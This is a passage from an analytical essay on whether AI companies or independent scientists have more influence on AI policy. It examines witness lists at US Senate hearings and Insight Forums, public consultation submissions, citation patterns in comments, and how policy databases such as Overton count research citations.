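Committees also need staff who know which scientists to call. In 1995 the new Republican majority cut committee staff and abolished the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised Congress on science. In the two House committees that had used the office most, researchers' share of witnesses then fell by at least 24 per cent relative to other committees. A shortage of scientists at a hearing may therefore reflect a lack of staff rather than a preference for industry.

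Ban and colleagues also measured the share of words associated with analysis in each House witness's testimony. Federal officials and researchers scored highest, and private citizens and religious groups scored lowest. The gap between officials and citizens was about 32 words in testimony that averaged 1,923 words. This measures vocabulary, so it can't show whether an official's analysis was right or whether legislators paid attention to it.

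### A recount of the Senate's AI oversight hearings

The six hearings Leach studied were all held by one Senate Judiciary subcommittee, which Blumenthal chaired. They covered rules for AI, principles for regulation, legislation, journalism, election deepfakes and the views of industry insiders. Leach writes that industry representatives made up 10 of the 16 participants, but she counts 21 witnesses in her methods section and names all 21 in her appendix. Leaving out whole hearings would not explain the difference, because no combination of the six panels adds up to 16.

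The appendix gives each witness's affiliation and one or more category labels, so readers can recalculate the shares under different rules. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University who had founded AI companies, has both academic and industry labels, as does Bengio. Other witnesses have labels such as "formerly Tech Industry".

| Coding rule | Industry | Academics | Others |
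|---|---|---|---|
| Any present or past technology label counts as industry | 13 (62%) | 4 (19%) | 4 (19%) |
| Main post on the day of the hearing | 9 (43%) | 7 (33%) | 5 (24%) |
| Only heads of frontier AI companies, and AI scientists whose main post is outside industry | 2 (10%) | 3 (14%) | 16 (76%) |

The first rule gives industry ten of sixteen, or 62.5 per cent, almost exactly the share in Leach's text. It also counts some of the industry's critics as industry, including William Saunders, who had left OpenAI, and Helen Toner, a Georgetown University researcher with a past industry tie. Under the main-post rule, Toner is an academic, and Saunders belongs to neither group. Margaret Mitchell, a prominent critic of large AI companies, counts as industry because she worked for Hugging Face, an AI start-up. David Evan Harris, who held both an advocacy post and a post at Berkeley, is an academic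 here because Leach labels him as one. Moving only Bengio and Marcus into industry would change the totals from 9–7 to 11–5 in industry's favour.

The third rule comes closest to comparing lab executives (Altman and Amodei) with independent scientists (Bengio, Marcus and Stuart Russell of Berkeley). If Microsoft counts as a frontier company, its president, Brad Smith, is a third executive. The other industry witnesses came from IBM, Nvidia, Hugging Face and three smaller firms, two of which sell tools for detecting deepfakes. These companies' interests in regulation may differ sharply from OpenAI's.

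All five people counted under the third rule testified at the first two hearings, in May and July 2023, which covered the general principles of AI regulation. The only other witness was Christina Montgomery of IBM, so the two hearings together had three industry witnesses and three scientists. The later hearings dealt with narrower subjects or called former insiders.

Scientists were better represented relative to business here than in Ban and colleagues' baseline. Under the main-post rule, and with the three media witnesses counted as business, there were 12 business witnesses and 7 academics, a ratio of 1.7 to one compared with the usual two to one. Both groups made up a much larger share of witnesses than normal because no federal official testified. But there were only 21 witnesses, so two different invitations could have put scientists below the baseline instead.

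Witnesses with equal seats at a hearing may also receive unequal attention. After the first hearing, four senators sent written questions to Altman, three to Marcus and two to Montgomery. Counting pages in the hearing's printed record would give a different ranking, because a report that the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, submitted fills more than 1,200 of the record's roughly 1,500 pages. Few senators are likely to have read the whole report, so the written questions are a better guide to their interest.

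### The closed AI Insight Forums

In the autumn of 2023, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer ran a series of private sessions called AI Insight Forums, arguing that ordinary committee hearings were not enough for AI. Fortune (2023) put the total at 165 guests over nine forums, and the attendance figures in *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (Miller, 2023) add up to the same number. Two people attended twice, so 163 different people attended.

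Miller counted 108 guests at the first six forums, including 44 from industry (41 per cent), nearly 40 from civil society and 14 from academia (13 per cent). Industry outnumbered academia by about three to one, a wider gap than at Blumenthal's hearings. But industry included Mastercard, Match Group and Indeed, and civil society included labour unions and think tanks. Miller lists 143 places at the second to ninth forums, and only two went to people from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, namely Aleksander Mądry, OpenAI's head of preparedness, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. Google itself sent two more people.

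The eighth forum, on extreme risks, most closely matches the contest between AI companies and outside scientists. Mądry and Kaplan both attended. Of the 17 guests, six worked for or invested in technology companies, five worked at universities, including Bengio and Russell, and six came from elsewhere, such as a trade union federation and a biosecurity firm. Russell told Miller that almost all the guests who put the probability of an AI catastrophe at zero had a financial interest in the matter. Russell was himself an advocate in that argument, and without a transcript nobody outside the room can check his description.

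The number of senators attending varied across the nine sessions. More than 65 came to the first forum, where about 60 per cent of the 22 guests were well-known figures from technology companies, including Altman, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk. Miller names six senators at the eighth, including the four hosts. If guests are weighted by the number of senators present, one guest at the first forum counts as much as about eleven at the eighth. Counting all guests equally therefore understates how much of the Senate's attention went to the heads of technology companies.

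The German Marshall Fund's *Taking Stock of the First AI Insight Forum* lists Deborah Raji, an expert on auditing algorithms, and the head of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, among the guests alongside the technology executives. Senator Elizabeth Warren therefore overstated the problem when she objected before the forum that the companies could lobby "without anybody to push back against them", as Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Zuckerberg Lead Parade of Tech Titans to Senate AI Event* reported. But senators could not ask questions at that session, so they could not test one guest's claims against another's. At later forums, equal places did not guarantee equal time. Several people at the fourth told Miller that the head of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, spoke a good deal, while Dominique Harrison of the Joint Center for Political and Economic Studies said she ran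 out of time to raise discrimination in banking again.

Because the forums were closed, they are better evidence of who had access to senators than of what those guests said there. Many guests released written statements, which show what they wanted senators to know but not how the discussion went.

### Later American hearings, Westminster and Brussels

In 2025, after Republicans had won control of the Senate, committees with other aims called very different witnesses. In May the Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing on winning the AI race. Its four witnesses were Altman, Smith, Lisa Su of the chip designer AMD and Michael Intrator of the cloud company CoreWeave. In June a House committee on competition with China heard from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and two policy specialists from outside the companies. In September a Senate Judiciary subcommittee examined harm from chatbots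 and called three parents, a children's advocacy group and the American Psychological Association.

Lab executives therefore took two of the twelve places, and university computer scientists took none. The sample is too small and hand-picked to establish a trend, but it shows how strongly a hearing's subject determines its witnesses. The chatbot hearing had no company witness, although it was probably the most damaging of the three for the companies. A witness's position can also change between hearings. In 2023 Altman asked senators for a licensing agency, but at the May 2025 hearing he told them that requiring government approval before a model's release would be disastrous for American leadership.

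The Commons science committee's inquiry into the governance of AI offers a small British comparison. Its first oral session, in January 2023, had four witnesses, none of them an AI lab executive. Two were Oxford researchers, Michael Osborne and Michael Cohen, who warned that advanced AI could threaten human survival. The other two came from techUK, the technology industry's trade association, and Jiva.ai, a small health AI company. Osborne had also co-founded an AI company, Mind Foundry, so three of the four witnesses would count as industry if any industry tie were enough. One session can't represent a whole inquiry, since committees often group witnesses by type and hear from companies and academics on different days.

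The same caution applies to the European Parliament, where committees publish programmes naming each speaker. A count of speakers at a single hearing could capture one political group's guests on one topic. A sounder count would cover every hearing a committee held on a bill and record which group proposed each speaker, where that information is public.

### Where the senators' ideas came from

Leach's main interest is in whether senators adopted the industry's way of thinking about AI. She worked from about 15 hours of recordings, sorting passages of one to six lines into themes and writing memos on the shared understandings of AI that she found. She drew on Steven Lukes's theory that power can work by shaping what people believe their interests to be, and on Langdon Winner's argument that general beliefs about technology affect how societies govern new inventions. She identified three narratives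 that industry witnesses often invoked and senators took up:

- AI will bring tremendous benefits, such as cures for disease and help with climate change, which make its harms seem worth accepting.
- AI is inevitable, so the government can't realistically stop or slow it.
- American companies build AI that carries American values, so light regulation protects the country against China. Leach calls this AI nationalism.

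The quotations clearly show that witnesses and senators shared these ideas, but they are weaker evidence that the ideas passed from one group to the other. Leach looked for industry-friendly framings and presents representative examples, but does not count how often senators voiced or rejected each idea. The order in which people spoke is also a problem for her account.

According to the official record of the first hearing, Blumenthal mentioned cures for cancer and better climate models in his opening statement, before any witness had spoken. Leach quotes Senator Dick Durbin on the "enormous" potential of AI as an example of a senator accepting the industry's claims, but that remark also came from an opening statement, and Durbin immediately added that the danger was "profound, as well".

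Durbin spoke before the witnesses, so that day's testimony can't have been the source of his optimism, but the senators could have picked up the idea earlier from companies' marketing. Durbin's example was software that turns a website sketched on a napkin into working code. OpenAI had given much the same demonstration two months before, when it launched GPT-4.

Timing is also a problem for the inevitability narrative. Leach pairs a Nvidia executive's remark that the AI "genie is already out of the bottle" with Senator Cory Booker's use of the same image. By her labels, Booker spoke at the first hearing and the executive at the third, four months later. Marcus also used the image at the first hearing, but he argued that more dangerous genies had not yet escaped and that people might choose never to release them.

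The evidence for AI nationalism fits Leach's account somewhat better. Altman said in his opening remarks that American leadership was "critical", and Senator Chris Coons later expressed concern about AI that reinforced the values of the Chinese Communist Party. But Blumenthal had already spoken of leading the world and promoting democratic values, and Senator Josh Hawley had mentioned China. Rivalry with China was also a familiar theme in Congress long before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

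Independent scientists voiced the first narrative themselves. Leach quotes Russell's estimate that human-level AI could be worth at least $14 quadrillion. Russell said in his written testimony that AI's potential to amplify the benefits of civilisation motivated his work (Russell, 2023, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*). Marcus was more guarded and said nobody yet knew whether the benefits would outweigh the risks. The scientists gave less support to the other two narratives. Bengio and Russell had signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, which assumes that people can slow AI down. Marcus proposed a neutral international body for AI safety, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN.

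Views on policy did not divide neatly between industry and science either. Senator Lindsey Graham asked the three witnesses at the first hearing whether a new agency should regulate AI. Altman and Marcus said yes, and Montgomery said no. When Senator John Kennedy asked for specific reforms, Altman proposed licences, safety tests and independent audits. Marcus proposed a safety review before wide release, an agency that could recall products, and money for safety research. A later bill with licences and pre-release testing would match both men's requests, so a researcher could not tell from testimony alone which of them had more influence.

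Blumenthal credited his witnesses with helping to shape policy. *Hearings on the Hill*, by Ban, Park and You, quotes him as saying in September 2023 that he could tie his proposed framework for AI law to comments by "Sam Altman or others who have testified before". This is better evidence that he adopted witnesses' ideas than a shared metaphor, but he was thanking witnesses at the time, which weakens it. He had also already called for testing, disclosure of risks, access for independent researchers and legal liability in his opening statement that May. Witnesses may have given him new ideas or lent respectable support to ideas he already had.

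A stronger test would compare what the same senators said about AI before and after the first hearing, and use senators who did not attend as a comparison group. If those who heard the companies' testimony changed their language more than their colleagues did, Leach's inference would be much more convincing.

Scientists had a substantial public voice in the Senate in 2023. They had as many seats as industry at the first two oversight hearings, and senators questioned them about the central issues. The response to the pause letter shows that this voice could still have little effect on policy. At the July hearing, where Bengio and Russell were two of the three witnesses, Blumenthal acknowledged that experts had called for a pause and said, "I don't think it's going to happen."

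## Submissions to public consultations

In a public consultation, a government invites anyone to comment in writing on a proposal or a set of questions by a fixed date. A US agency that wants to make a rule publishes a draft and opens a docket, an online folder for the draft, the supporting analyses and the comments. The public usually has 30 to 90 days to comment, according to *What Happens to a Public Comment After It Is Submitted*, a guide from EDGI, a group that tracks federal environmental data. The British government and the European Commission rely more on online questionnaires.

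Companies and scientists are easiest to compare in consultations, because everyone answers the same questions by the same deadline, whereas senators ask each witness different questions. Governments often publish the replies, so a researcher can read what OpenAI and a university each told the same agency in the same month. However, people can submit comments without being invited, unlike witnesses who testify.

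In the United States, an agency's duty to respond to comments depends on the type of consultation. An agency that proposes a binding rule "must consider and respond" to significant comments, the Supreme Court wrote in a 2015 case that Levin (2025) discusses in the Yale Law Journal Forum. If the agency ignores a serious objection, a court may strike down the rule. An agency has no such duty when it issues a request for information, which asks for ideas before any rule exists. The consultation for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, a 2025 policy statement without the force of law, was a request for information.

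### Who responds

The White House asked for comments on the AI Action Plan in February 2025 and published 10,068 of them that April. In *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) used a language model to remove comments it classified as vague or unserious and sort the rest into three groups.

| Group | Comments | Who it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Big Tech | 16 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and twelve other large firms, among them Uber and Lockheed Martin |
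| Small Tech | 249 | Other technology companies and venture capital firms |
| Civil society | 9,318 | Individuals, academics, non-profits, media, governments, all trade associations, and large companies outside technology |
| Discarded | 485 | Comments without a usable opinion on policy |

"Civil society" makes up 97 per cent of the remaining comments, but most of these came from private individuals. IAPP's *AI in every home*, an analysis from an association of privacy professionals, put the number of comments from all organisations at about 755. Subtracting the 265 from technology and venture capital firms leaves roughly 490 from other organisations, so about 95 per cent of the "civil society" comments came from individuals. This estimate is rough because the two teams sorted the comments separately.

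The group also includes some of industry's main lobbyists. Under the coding rule, the US Chamber of Commerce and the Business Software Alliance count as civil society, as do JPMorgan Chase and PepsiCo. Carvão and colleagues also moved one non-profit made up of technology companies from Big Tech to civil society. This hardly affects the averages for all 9,318 comments, because most come from individuals. But if an analyst excluded individuals, the remaining 490 or so comments would combine the Chamber of Commerce with civil rights groups, and their average view on whether federal law should override state AI laws would represent neither.

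Carvão and colleagues read 45 submissions more closely and grouped six trade associations separately, which makes that part of the study more useful. They found that nearly all the companies wanted American leadership in AI and many wanted a single federal standard, but they disagreed about safety. OpenAI, Meta and Amazon stressed speed, while Anthropic argued that the government should require developers to test their systems if there was evidence of critical risks to national security. Advocacy groups more often asked for audits that a court could enforce and for ways to compensate people harmed by AI systems. The 45 submissions include some from professional bodies and a Harvard research network, but none from an individual scientist.

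The study's labels for each commenter's general outlook need more caution than its group labels. In a trial, two language models agreed on about 99 per cent of the group labels but only about 85 per cent of the outlooks, and they could both be wrong even where they agreed. The study also instructed the model to label a comment "National Security Hawk" if it stressed American AI leadership in the context of international competition. A company that used patriotic language to argue for lighter rules could therefore receive the same label as a defence specialist. The study also discarded a comment that began "AI has no place in the future of America", although this is a view on policy.

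Smaller consultations give different rankings. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, counted 326 responses to a 2024 US request for comment on AI models that anyone can download. Individuals sent 241, firms and trade associations 39, and universities and other research bodies 25. In an Australian consultation, firms and associations outnumbered research bodies by 136 to 66. In a Colombian one, however, academics sent 42 of the 73 responses and the private sector 18. The Colombian ministry asked about expertise and did little to publicize the consultation, which may have skewed the responses toward specialists. Aaronson and Moreno found little sign that officials in any of the three countries had acted on the responses.

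The largest recent British example is the consultation on copyright and AI that the government opened in December 2024. It drew 11,520 responses, according to the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*. IPWatchdog's *Respondents to UK AI Consultation Overwhelmingly Want AI Companies to License Copyrighted* (2025) reported that 88 per cent of online respondents wanted AI developers to need a licence for copyrighted work in every case. Only 3 per cent chose the government's preferred option, a copyright exception from which rights holders could opt out, according to *Copyright and AI training*, a summary by the law firm Birketts.

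The government attributed the result partly to the large number of creators who took part. Most technology-sector respondents, including AI developers, supported an exception (Complete Music Update, 2025). The percentages therefore measure how well each side mobilised and can't show whether officials gave Google's submission more weight than an illustrator's. They also provide little information about scientists, most of whom had no direct stake in the dispute between developers and creators.

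### What each group cites

Counting submissions treats a two-line email and a 60-page technical paper as equal. Tran and colleagues looked instead at the evidence commenters supplied. They searched the US Federal Register for AI terms and got 208 results. They kept 40 dockets, from ten agencies, that were closely related to AI and had led to a government response, such as guidance or a report. They used a language model to extract citations from the 2,664 comments that passed their filters, and checked its output against 101 comments they had marked up by hand. The model scored between 0.81 and 0.86, where 1 would mean it found every citation and made no false ones.

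The researchers then used a regression to estimate how many sources each group would cite in a comment of the same length. The regression allowed for differences between dockets and for organisations that commented more than once.

| Commenter | Citations relative to business | Expected citations in a comment of typical length |
|---|---|---|
| University | 2.40 | 9.6 |
| Civil society organisation | 2.32 | 9.3 |
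| Government body | 2.15 | 8.6 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 | 6.7 |
| Business | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| Individual | 0.62 | 2.5 |

The differences among the top four groups are too small to be statistically reliable, but all four clearly cited more than businesses did. The gap was widest for research articles, which universities cited about eight times as often as businesses did (plausible range 4.6 to 14.6). Civil society organisations cited research more than three times as often as businesses did. Businesses relied mostly on websites, a category that ranges from news stories to companies' own technical reports.

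Trade associations cited research about as often as individual firms did, but cited legal sources 3.3 times as often and government documents 2.3 times as often. Tran and colleagues suggest a division of labour in which companies describe their experience and their associations make the legal case. If so, counting only companies' comments understates the evidence on industry's side. Classing the associations as civil society, as Carvão and colleagues did, would attribute the associations' legal citations to the companies' usual opponents.

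In the regression, universities cite about 2.4 times as many sources as businesses in comments of equal length, and doubling a comment's length goes with the same increase. The regression therefore predicts that a company's 20-page comment will cite about as many sources as a university's ten-page comment. The universities' lead is in citation density, and an official who has to read the whole docket may care more about the total.

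Tran and colleagues also examined how often commenters cited their own organisation's work. Of 779 commenters, 56 per cent did so at least once, but 38 of them supplied 2,093 of the 3,817 self-citations. Those 38 averaged about 55 each, compared with about two each for the other 741. This is partly because an organisation that comments often and cites heavily has more chances to cite itself. The researchers found that habits differ too. Even after they adjusted for length and total citations, self-citation rates among organisations of the same type ranged from about a sixth of the typical rate to nearly six times it.

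The type of organisation explained very little. Of the 38 organisations, 13 were civil society organisations, ten were businesses, nine were universities and six were trade associations. A company that has tested its own model, or a professor who has studied the problem for years, may have the best evidence available, so self-citation isn't necessarily a fault. It becomes a problem when officials hear mainly from a few organisations that each present their own work as the state of knowledge.

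Companies also relied more on preprints, which have not been peer reviewed, when citing their own research. Preprints made up 64 per cent of these citations, compared with 38 per cent when universities cited their own research, though the company figure is based on only 117 citations. Across all commenters, 42 per cent of research citations were to preprints, with no reliable difference between groups of commenters. This overall share is close to that in recent official AI policy documents.

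### The information capture hypothesis

These findings bear on a theory that the legal scholar Wendy Wagner called information capture, in which well-resourced participants can gain control of a rule by submitting so much technical material that officials and other groups cannot keep up. Holm and Goodwin (2025), in *Beyond Notice-and-Comment*, describe a pattern that would fit this theory. Individuals tend to send mass comments with little new information, while organised interests send enormous ones that seem aimed at "packing the record" for later lawsuits.

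Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that comments alone are a means of information capture. If they were, AI companies' comments should contain the most technical evidence, but the study found the reverse. Tran and colleagues add that the companies' sparse citations are at odds with the industry's calls for "evidence-based policymaking".

The result is good evidence against the claim that companies overwhelm regulators with published research, since universities and civil society groups cite more of it per page. It is weaker evidence against Wagner, whose concern was total volume, because the comparison adjusts for length. It also measures citations rather than information. A company can spend ten pages describing unpublished tests of its own model without citing anything, and no outsider could check the account. A stronger test would compare how much technical material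 each group submitted in total and how much of it only the submitter could verify.

### What each group asks for

The European Commission's 2020 consultation on its White Paper on AI, an early outline of what became the AI Act, is better suited to comparing positions because it included questions with fixed answer options. It received 1,216 contributions, of which 505 came from identifiable organisations based in the EU or with an office there. About 40 per cent of those were businesses or business associations. Respondents rated the importance of six possible harms, such as discrimination and threats to safety, and of six mandatory requirements, such as human oversight and record-keeping. The table gives each group's average rating, estimated by regression, on a scale from 1 to 5.

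| Group | Concern about harms | Importance of mandatory requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic institutions | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| Non-governmental organisations | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others, such as trade unions and public authorities | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Academics were more worried than businesses and wanted stricter rules, and on both measures they were closer to campaigners than to companies. But every group thought mandatory requirements were important, and businesses and academics differed by only about a third of a point on that question. Technology companies scored slightly lower than other businesses (4.06 against 4.22), but the difference could be due to chance. The gap between businesses and everyone else was wider in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors.

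The small gap may partly reflect the questions, which let respondents call every requirement important without saying what they would give up for it. A company that supports human oversight in principle may still fight a costly version of it. The consultation is also a poor guide to what frontier AI companies later wanted from the Act's rules on general-purpose models, because it closed more than two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT and only about a quarter of the businesses were technology companies. Companies and academics both endorsed oversight and record-keeping, so the inclusion of those requirements in the final Act is not evidence that either group prevailed.

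### Whether better-evidenced submissions win

Tran and colleagues could not test whether the universities' extra citations influenced officials. They did not examine how commenters used each source, and many of the 40 consultations never produced a regulation to compare with what commenters wanted. The best evidence on how agencies respond comes from other areas of American rulemaking.

About two-thirds of the agency citations that Love studied came with no change to the binding text. Agencies' legal duty to respond to comments helps explain this, since an agency can meet that duty by giving its reasons for rejecting a comment. The remaining third came with a change, but the agency may have had other reasons for making it.

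The Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen?*, an older analysis of rules with large economic effects, counted issues instead of citations and found a somewhat higher rate of success. Agencies made changes on 42 per cent of the issues that commenters raised. Requests to clarify wording succeeded more than half the time, while requests to change the substance succeeded much less often. Agencies gave their most detailed replies to arguments about a rule's legal basis but rarely changed policy in response to them, so the length of an official reply is a poor measure of a commenter's success.

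Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, broke rules from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) into separate duties, such as a deadline or a reporting requirement, and matched them with 70,075 comments. The EPA revised 69 per cent of the duties that five or more commenters had addressed, compared with 52 per cent of the rest. Much of that gap may come from differences between rules, since rules that attract many comments may also change more. When Fan and Yao compared duties within the same rule, the effect was smaller and statistically inconclusive. Duties that drew opposition were about as likely to change as duties that drew support.

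Comments in the sample addressed only 684 of the 12,243 proposed duties, so even if the EPA had revised all 684, about 89 per cent of its revisions would have been to duties that none of those comments addressed. Internal reviews, lawsuits and legal deadlines could explain many of these revisions. The true share without a related comment is probably lower, because more than half of the comments in the wider EPA collection consisted only of an attached file, which is how many organisations submit their views, and the researchers recovered text from just 1,634 attachments.

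The study also found that comparing texts can be a misleading way to measure success. A program that scored the similarity of wording classed 58 heavily discussed duties as lightly edited, but only 15 remained in that category after human readers checked the labels. Changing a deadline from 30 days to 90, for example, alters what a company has to do but leaves almost all the words in place.

Some evidence suggests that quality helps. In *Why Comment?*, Benjamin Kinnard (2026) studied comments from members of Congress on rules proposed by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. The commission responded more to higher-quality comments than to those from powerful members. But Kinnard measured responsiveness by whether the final rule cited the comment, and Love found that citations often lead to no change. Tran and colleagues also point to a survey of 115 former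 EPA regulators, who said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. The survey is useful for learning what officials like to receive, but people tend to describe their own decisions as guided by evidence.

The closest study of the government's response to submissions on AI policy is *Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026), which covers the AI Action Plan. It used software to identify the main topics in the submissions and in the finished plan. The plan mostly reflected the private sector's concerns with security, policies and development, and gave less prominence to individuals' worries about the effects of AI on people's lives. IAPP found that nearly all of the more than 9,000 individuals who commented had raised copyright, a subject the plan never mentions.

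The overlap in topics is weaker evidence that companies persuaded the White House. The administration had already committed to American "dominance" in AI in a January 2025 executive order, before it asked for comments. The companies may have shaped that commitment earlier, or they may have written their submissions to suit it. Comparing topics also hides disagreements, since a company that wants looser export controls and a scientist who wants tighter ones are both writing about security. Matching individual company requests with passages in the plan measures influence more directly.

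This evidence suggests that a well-supported submission is more likely to get a reply than to change the policy. Scientists and civil society groups supplied more evidence per page than companies did, but nobody has shown that this gave them more influence over American AI policy, or that companies lost influence by supplying less. To find out, researchers could take a proposed AI rule and its final version, list every change that commenters requested, and check whether well-documented requests were adopted more often than poorly documented ones on the same provision. The most revealing cases would be requests that the agency had already said it opposed. Few AI consultations allow this test so far, because many ended in guidance or a report rather than a final rule.

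## Citations in official documents

When a government report cites a paper, someone working on the report has found the paper and judged it worth naming. A citation is therefore stronger evidence of uptake than a submission that officials may never have opened. Researchers can also count millions of citations, which is not possible with meetings. But most official documents cite no research, and the databases used for these counts probably miss much of what AI companies publish.

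### How databases count citations

Most large counts rely on Overton, which launched in 2019 and indexes policy documents from governments, think tanks and intergovernmental organisations such as the OECD. Its software searches the full text for strings that look like references, picks out details such as the title and year, and looks for a match in Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications. A match supplies a DOI, the permanent identifier that most journals give their articles. An analyst can use the DOI to look up the authors and their employers in an academic database, then sort the cited works into groups.

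*Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (Murat, Fang and colleagues, 2026) examined the 17.5 million documents that Overton held in June 2025.

| Source of document | Share of all documents | Share citing at least one scholarly work |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | 85.7% | 4.7% |
| Intergovernmental organisations | 8.0% | 20.9% |
| Think tanks | 6.0% | 31.0% |
| Other, mainly document repositories | 0.3% | 68.3% |
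| All | 100% | 7.7% |

Fewer than one in twenty government documents cite research. Think tanks cite it far more often, so if a professor has 50 "policy citations", most may come from think tanks and very few from governments.

A few long reports can also dominate a total. One document in Overton has 14,633 scholarly references, while more than nine in ten documents have none. So instead of taking the ordinary average, Murat and colleagues added one to each document's number of references, averaged the logarithms, converted the result back and subtracted one. For ten documents, of which nine have no references and one has 99, the ordinary average is 9.9 and theirs is about 0.6. For all of Overton, the two figures are 1.36 and 0.17. A comparison of companies and scientists should report both the number of documents that cite each group and the total number of citations.

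*Science cited in policy documents* (Fang, Dudek and colleagues, 2024) found that, by June 2020, policy documents in Overton had cited 3.9 per cent of 18.3 million papers published between 2010 and 2019. The share was 12.3 per cent in the social sciences and humanities but only 0.93 per cent in mathematics and computer science, so a typical computer scientist has little chance of a policy citation. Citations also take years to build up. Policy documents had cited 6.5 per cent of the papers from 2010 and 0.8 per cent of those from 2019. A count made today would therefore miss most of the citations that recent AI papers will eventually receive.

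In the two studies, the share of Overton's documents that cited research fell from about 14.5 per cent in 2020 to 7.7 per cent in 2025. This does not mean that governments are losing interest in science, because the index also grew from 2.7 million documents to 17.5 million, and a growing share of them came from governments, which cite research least.

Neither study measured how many references Overton misses. The number could be substantial, because Overton's developers prefer missing a real reference to recording a false one. Other published match rates do not measure these misses either. Furnas and Wang (2026), in *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, linked 94.6 per cent of the references that Overton had found in congressional documents to an academic database, but did not count the references Overton had missed. To do that, someone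 would have to read a sample of documents and compare their references with Overton's records by hand.

The missed citations probably affect AI companies and scientists unequally. When a company releases a model, it often publishes a system card, a document that describes the model's tests and risks but rarely has a DOI. Preprints are also easy to miss, because the largest server for AI papers registers its DOIs with an agency other than Crossref. Journal articles, which come mostly from universities, are the easiest to match. An Overton count may therefore understate how often governments cite the companies.

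### Why laws cite so little

A statute sets out duties, powers and penalties. Its drafters don't need to cite evidence, because its authority comes from the legislature that passed it. The reasons appear in other documents. The European Commission publishes an impact assessment alongside a major proposal, a US agency explains a new rule in a preamble, and British departments produce white papers. These documents may cite hundreds of works because they are meant to persuade readers that the policy is sound. Murat and colleagues found that documents on legal topics were the least likely to cite research, though they often cited other policy documents.

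The EU AI Act is a partial exception. One of its recitals (the introductory paragraphs that explain a law's aims) refers to ethics guidelines that a Commission expert group published in 2019. The group included academics, company staff and campaigners, so this rare mention can't be credited to the companies or the scientists alone.

Counting citations in statutes would give both groups a score near zero, even if one of them had dictated a clause. Citations in impact assessments and reports show who supplied the published reasons for a policy, which may differ from the reasons that persuaded ministers.

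### Studies of AI policy documents

A study of "AI policy research" may include no government documents. Suh, Bang and Han (2025), in *The Shift Towards Preprints in AI Policy Research*, compared the use of preprints in the United States, Europe and South Korea from 2015 to 2024. They searched an academic database for papers matching "AI" and "policy", found 6,252 from the United States, 6,165 from Europe and 1,045 from South Korea, and counted those that cited preprints. Preprint use grew in all three regions, most sharply in the United States, where the growth followed the start of the Covid-19 pandemic and the release of ChatGPT.

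These figures show what academics writing about AI policy cite, not what officials cite. Suh and colleagues also say that American policy documents cite preprints while the EU relies on peer-reviewed work, but they give only a few examples and no count. They later withdrew this version of the study, so its regional comparison needs caution too.

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *How does scientific research influence policymaking?*, collected nearly 10,000 policy documents on AI, with more than 1.6 million links to research articles, and separated direct citations from indirect ones. An indirect citation occurs when, for example, an OECD report cites a paper and a national strategy then cites the OECD report. Intergovernmental organisations were important intermediaries, so a count of direct citations alone would miss much of how research reaches governments. Research from EU countries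 mainly served those organisations and the EU, while American research supported policy both at home and abroad.

Policy citations also tend to go to a few people. *Influential scientists shape knowledge flows* (2025) describes a small group of scientists who receive a disproportionate share of citations from intergovernmental organisations. This concentration is strong in mature fields such as climate modelling and weaker in data science. A high citation total for "scientists" may therefore come from a few well-connected people, just as a high total for "industry" may come from a few large firms.

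### How party control changes the science that Congress cites

How often congressional documents cite science depends heavily on which party controls the committee. Furnas, LaPira and Wang studied 49,345 committee reports and hearing documents, and 191,118 publications from 121 think tanks with a clear ideological leaning, in *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy*. Documents from committees under Democratic control were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science as those from committees under Republican control. When a committee passed from Republican to Democratic control, its documents gained an average of 196 citations to science over the next two-year Congress.

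The parties also cited largely different papers, with only 5 to 6 per cent of cited papers appearing in both sides' documents. Some of this separation is unavoidable, because a paper cited only once can't appear in both. To estimate how much overlap chance would produce, Furnas and colleagues shuffled the party labels at random while keeping each party's and each paper's total citations the same. The shuffled data showed an overlap of 12 to 13 per cent, more than double the real figure.

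Different priorities explain part of the gap, but the gap remained when the researchers matched documents on the same subject. In one pair on the minimum wage, the left-leaning Urban Institute cited research on who gains and loses income, while the right-leaning Employment Policies Institute cited research almost entirely on employment. Only one of the 62 papers they cited appeared in both documents. In their 2026 follow-up, Furnas and Wang found that computer science was among the fields with the least agreement. Both parties cited the same papers only 20 to 25 per cent as often as chance would predict.

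Neither study is about AI policy, and the data end before ChatGPT's release, but the studies still affect how to interpret a count of AI citations. If congressional documents cited fewer AI scientists after Republicans took control of the Senate in 2025, the change of party might explain the drop even if scientists were as active as before. Most of the hearing documents are transcripts and witness statements, so a professor who cites a paper in testimony can add to the citation count even if no senator reads the paper.

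### Coding a reference list by hand

The large databases sort cited works more readily by field, country or party than by whether the authors worked for an AI company, so an analyst comparing companies with scientists needs to code the references by hand. Suitable documents would be the Generative AI Profile that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2024, the British government's 2023 discussion paper on frontier AI, and the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act. The impact assessment predates ChatGPT and the system cards for GPT-4 and its successors, so a low share of company citations there could reflect its date.

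Counting citations by sector requires a rule for classifying co-authored papers. *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* (Färber and Tampakis, 2023) classes a paper as joint if its authors' affiliations include both a company and a university. It reports about 72,000 purely academic papers, 3,800 joint papers and 1,500 company-only papers published in journals and at conferences from 2012 onward. For official documents, the scheme also needs a government category and a broader independent category that includes non-profit research bodies.

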